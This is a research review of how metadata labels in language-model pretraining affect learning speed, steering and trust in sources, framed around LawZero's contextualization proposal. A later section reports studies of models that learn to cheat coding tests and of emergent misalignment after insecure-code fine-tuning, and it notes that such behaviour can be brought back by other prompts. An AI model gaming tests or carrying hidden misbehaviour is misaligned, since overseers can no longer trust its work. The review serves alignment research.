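Suppose that half of all texts about a company's chief executive come from an encyclopaedia and half from a joke forum. The next statement is true 95% of the time in the encyclopaedia and 20% of the time on the forum. If the opening words give no evidence about the source, a perfect model assigns a probability of 57.5% to a true statement. A label naming the encyclopaedia raises this to 95%. A long opening in an encyclopaedic style that makes the encyclopaedia 98% likely raises it almost as much, to 93.5%.

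The label adds most when the text reveals little about its source, as the criteria of Müller and colleagues imply. But the label only changes which source the model imitates, and the model is not trained to identify which statements are true.

### Web addresses in front of documents

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. For the first 90% of training, each document began with the address of its website. For the last 10%, the documents had no addresses, so that the model would also work without them.

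That final phase was necessary. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3% on ten sets of test questions without addresses, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. With the final phase, the average was 56.7%. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so using addresses reduced the data needed by a third.

The gain was uneven. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points on a set of science questions but fell by 1.6 on a set about social situations. The model did not get better at predicting new web text. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but they found gains at four model sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, and with three collections of web text.

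They also put a web address in front of the test questions. For each test they invented a suitable one, such as the address of a fictional quiz site, without trying alternatives. This raised the model's average score from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the ordinary model gained only 0.1 points. When asked common-sense questions without being shown solved examples, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a real trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address made toxic output less likely.

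These experiments measured learning speed and steerability. The test questions were new to the model, but Gao and colleagues did not test it on any kind of source it hadn't seen in training.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a similar reduction in the training data needed, using a model of about the same size and a collection of educational web pages. Training with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion. The final scores differed by about a point, 47.8% with addresses and 46.7% without, but scores rise slowly late in training, so a small gain can take much more data. The advantage also depended on putting five solved examples before each test question. Without the examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%.

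They could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' two-phase method. When they tested it, it scored 46.7%, the same as ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, models or test software may explain this. Their own version mixed in unlabelled documents throughout training.

### When labels do harm

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied why the benefit might depend on examples in the prompt. They used artificial languages, for which they knew exactly what each label revealed.

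Each sentence starts as a single symbol. In each of five rounds, a rule replaces every symbol with two or three new ones, so the finished sentence has between 32 and 243 symbols. Each round uses one of two rulebooks, and the five choices make up the sentence's grammar, so there are 2⁵ = 32 grammars. The labels revealed none of these choices, the first one, the first three or all five. Half of the training sentences and all the test sentences had blank labels.

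The test gave a model the beginning of a sentence and asked it to write the rest. The table shows the percentage of sentences that followed the rules throughout:

| Choices revealed by the training labels | First 5 symbols given | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| One | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| Three | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| All five | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

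With long openings, partial labels improved the results by two to seven points. With an opening of five symbols, detailed labels were disastrous.

Higuchi and colleagues explain the result with the two factors in the formula above. A label makes it easier to learn how each source continues a text, but a model that often receives the label gets less practice working out the source itself. A long opening makes the source easy to identify, so the model can use what it learned from the labels. With a short opening, it guesses the source badly. To check this, they tried to identify the grammar from the networks' internal activity. After five symbols, this worked about as well as chance for the models trained on three or five choices, and clearly better for the model trained without labels.

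All the models predicted the next symbol equally well on average, even right after a short opening, which fits this explanation less neatly. Small errors may add up, since one wrong symbol spoils a sentence. A model that is right 99.8% of the time completes 100 symbols without a mistake in 82% of cases, but one that is right 97.5% of the time does so in only 8%.

The damage was much smaller with real text. In tests without solved examples, Fan and colleagues' model trained with addresses did as well as the ordinary one, and a model trained with quality scores scored about a point lower. The grammar experiment is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the harm. It also used the same 32 grammars in training and testing, so it measured how models perform with too little information about a familiar source, not how they perform with an unfamiliar source.

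### Which labels help

Fan and colleagues concluded that only web addresses speed up learning, because quality scores and broad topic labels did not. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that the other labels had been too coarse. The table shows the follow-up's averages over nine tests beside Gao and colleagues' averages over ten. The two columns come from different models and data, so only differences within a column are meaningful.

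| Label in front of each document | Ten tests (%) | Nine tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 56.7 | 47.7 |
| A random string for each website | 56.7 | – |
| Only the ending of the address, such as "org" | 56.2 | – |
| Topic in free wording | 56.6 | 47.3 |
| One of 576 combinations of topic and format | – | 46.7 |
| Quality score in tenths | – | 47.3 |
| Quality score rounded to three levels | – | 46.6 |

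Random strings worked as well as real addresses. The model therefore benefits from knowing which documents share a source, even if the label contains no other information about that source. Invariant causal prediction likewise needs to know only which examples share an environment. The words in an address presumably do matter for steering, because the address of an invented quiz site can only influence a model that has learned what such names suggest.

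Part of the gain may not require a record. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues put five blank tokens that the model could learn to use in front of every document, and this raised the average to 47.1%. Another version put the label after the document and trained the model to predict it from the text, an ability that got worse in the grammar experiment. With free topic descriptions as labels, this version also reached 47.3%.

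In *KoCo*, Li, Cai and Shen (2026) used labels closer to what LawZero wants to record. A language model larger than the ones they were training classified each document by source (academic or personal, for example), type of content and how long the information would stay valid. Training from scratch with these labels was about 30% faster. In a second experiment, they continued training a model that Gao and colleagues had trained with addresses. It averaged 53.48% with the three labels and 51.64% without them. Leaving out the source label lowered the 53.48% average by only 0.05 points, so the improvement can't have depended much on the source.

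Developers of large models have also adopted the method. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes putting labels for content type, language, domain and source before each training text.

### Steering a model is not the same as making it accurate

Fan and colleagues also exaggerated the effect of a label. They computed the model's scores for the next word with and without it and combined them:

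score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

The label has no effect at γ = 0, its normal effect at γ = 1, and a stronger effect at larger values. With a label for health articles and γ = 1.5, an AI judge's rating of the model's texts on health rose from 8.0 to 9.1 out of 10. The same procedure did not improve the texts of a model trained without labels. With a label for a fashion blog and γ = 2, the model followed the label correctly but falsely stated that Julius Caesar died because of his taste in makeup.

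Labels can also make a model's answers more truthful. Li and colleagues tested their model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and found that a label chosen to suit the test raised its score from 36.6% to 40.4%. The test is relevant to LawZero's aim because it involves telling facts from popular claims. However, a person chose the label, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can determine which sources to rely on for a new question.

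The newest work in this line tries to make steering last. Castillo and colleagues feed descriptions of the upcoming text through a separate channel that the text can't change, and report that the steering still works against prompts designed to defeat it.

### Facts that depend on the place

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, came closer to testing models on unfamiliar cases. They trained models on news articles, with or without labels for web address, country and continent. They asked the models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They asked each question twice, with a different country in the label each time, and a model passed if it favoured the right answer both times.

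Both kinds of model received the country label during the test, so only their training differed. With 1 billion parameters, the pass rate was 7.8% for the model trained with labels and 6.0% for the model trained without them. With 3 billion, the rates were 24.1% and 21.4%. Training with labels helped, but increasing the model's size helped far more, and even the best model failed about three quarters of the pairs. On six outside tests of geographical and cultural knowledge, the larger model trained with labels improved significantly on three.

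These questions are new, but they concern countries in the training data. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore trained eight more models, each without the news from one of four continents. These models were worse at predicting articles from the continent they had not seen, whether or not they had labels. Similarly, the label "C" in the running example is useless to a learner that has seen only A and B. The researchers conclude that labels help a model to organise what it has seen but can't replace missing data.

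That conclusion is based on comparing models trained on data from a continent with models that were not. To judge robustness, one would also have to compare models trained with and without labels by testing them on the continent absent from both models' training data.

### Learning which sources to trust

A label could also teach a model how much to believe a source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. They gave 4,000 famous people meaningless aliases and used two random strings as tags, each standing for a source:

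1. In the first stage, the model trained on statements such as "[tag] xyz Cleopatra", meaning that xyz is Cleopatra. As separate examples, it trained on questions and answers about xyz. With the reliable tag, the answers always fitted the named person. With the unreliable tag, they never did.
2. In the second stage, the model trained on statements about new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions.
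3. The test asked questions about the new aliases, such as what xyz did for a living.

The model answered as if it had absorbed more of the new statements with the reliable tag. All the statements in the second stage were correct, and the tags were random, with no meaning of their own, so any difference came from what the model had learned about the tags. The main experiment used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 20 repetitions.

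Of the experiments described so far, this one gives the most direct evidence that a record of sources affects what a model learns from new claims. It measured accuracy on new claims from familiar sources, but didn't test what happens when a source's reliability changes, as in the example of the newspaper with a new owner.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences small but significant. In the first stage, the unreliable source was wrong every time, so an ideal learner would have rejected all of its statements. The model still learned some of them. It trusted the reliable source more, but by much less than the data justified.

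The other conditions give a mixed picture:

- **How reliable the tag was.** If both tags were right half the time, the tag made no difference. If the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the model absorbed false statements with the first tag more than true ones with the second. That is sensible for claims it can't check, but these contradicted the answers in its own training data.
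- **An unfamiliar tag.** When asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better on statements with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this. It didn't happen when they merged the two training stages.
- **Word order.** The effect largely depended on the person's name coming last in the statement.
- **Model size.** The effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size. It also appeared, weakly, in a small model trained from scratch, and in a network that classified images.

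The effect may come from *gradients*, the directions in which training examples push a model's parameters. After the first stage, a statement with the reliable tag pushed the parameters in a direction more similar to that of the matching questions and answers, so learning the statement also improved the answers. Training on larger batches of examples weakened the effect, as this explanation predicts, but it also made the model worse at everything else.

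With the standard word order, Krasheninnikov and colleagues examined the model's internal activity while it answered a question, but could not tell which tag the statement had carried. The model had apparently discounted the claim during training without keeping track of its source. If so, it could not easily revise its belief after later evidence that the source was unreliable. A learner that works as LawZero proposes should be able to.

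### Instructions that account for bad examples

A record can also describe why an example looks the way it does. For example, ordinary fine-tuning on programs that pass a test by cheating teaches a model to cheat. *Inoculation prompting* adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt. When later prompts leave out that request, the model cheats less than it would after ordinary fine-tuning.

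Wichers and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Inoculation Prompting* with code that works only on the supplied test case. They expected an instruction to protect better the more strongly it brings out the behaviour. This is plausible because, when a model chooses between an honest program and a cheating one, training on a cheating example raises its score for cheating in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives to cheating. If p is 0.02 after an ordinary request, this factor is 0.98. If the instruction has already raised p to 0.90, the factor is only 0.10, so there is much less for the model to learn. The instruction accounts for the cheating as γ accounts for a hospital's high rate of diagnoses in the random-intercept model.

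Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Instructions that mentioned malice prevented this almost completely, and ones that only mentioned being evil were somewhat less effective. The instruction doesn't have to name the behaviour: after the model had learned that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, telling it that it was Bob could serve as the instruction for examples in Spanish. This supports the explanation, because that instruction can only work through what the model had already learned about Bob.

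Both papers tested how models responded to requests unlike those in training, which is more direct evidence about robustness than faster learning is. But Tan and colleagues found that other instructions could bring the behaviour back fairly easily. Even telling the model that it writes secure code restored some of the misbehaviour. The model had still learned the behaviour and associated it with certain contexts, including some that a person would consider harmless. Wichers and colleagues studied only training on fixed examples and left reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, to future work.

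### Tests of contextualization

None of these experiments tests contextualization. Bengio and colleagues want a record for every statement and a model that estimates the probability that a claim is true, whereas metadata conditioning uses one label for a whole document and still trains the model to continue the text. None of the papers listed on LawZero's research page in November 2026 tests contextualization either. They explain the proposal and its motivation, or study other questions, such as whether a language model can detect changes to its internal activity.

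The tag experiment comes closest to answering this question because it tests what a model takes to be true. A direct test could extend it to natural text. Two models would train on the same statements, one with sources and one without, and then estimate the probability of new claims. Some claims should come from familiar sources, some from new ones and some from sources that have become less reliable. The test should also include claims that many sources copied from one another and claims that many sources made independently, since the proposal's advantage over ordinary text should be greatest for these claims.
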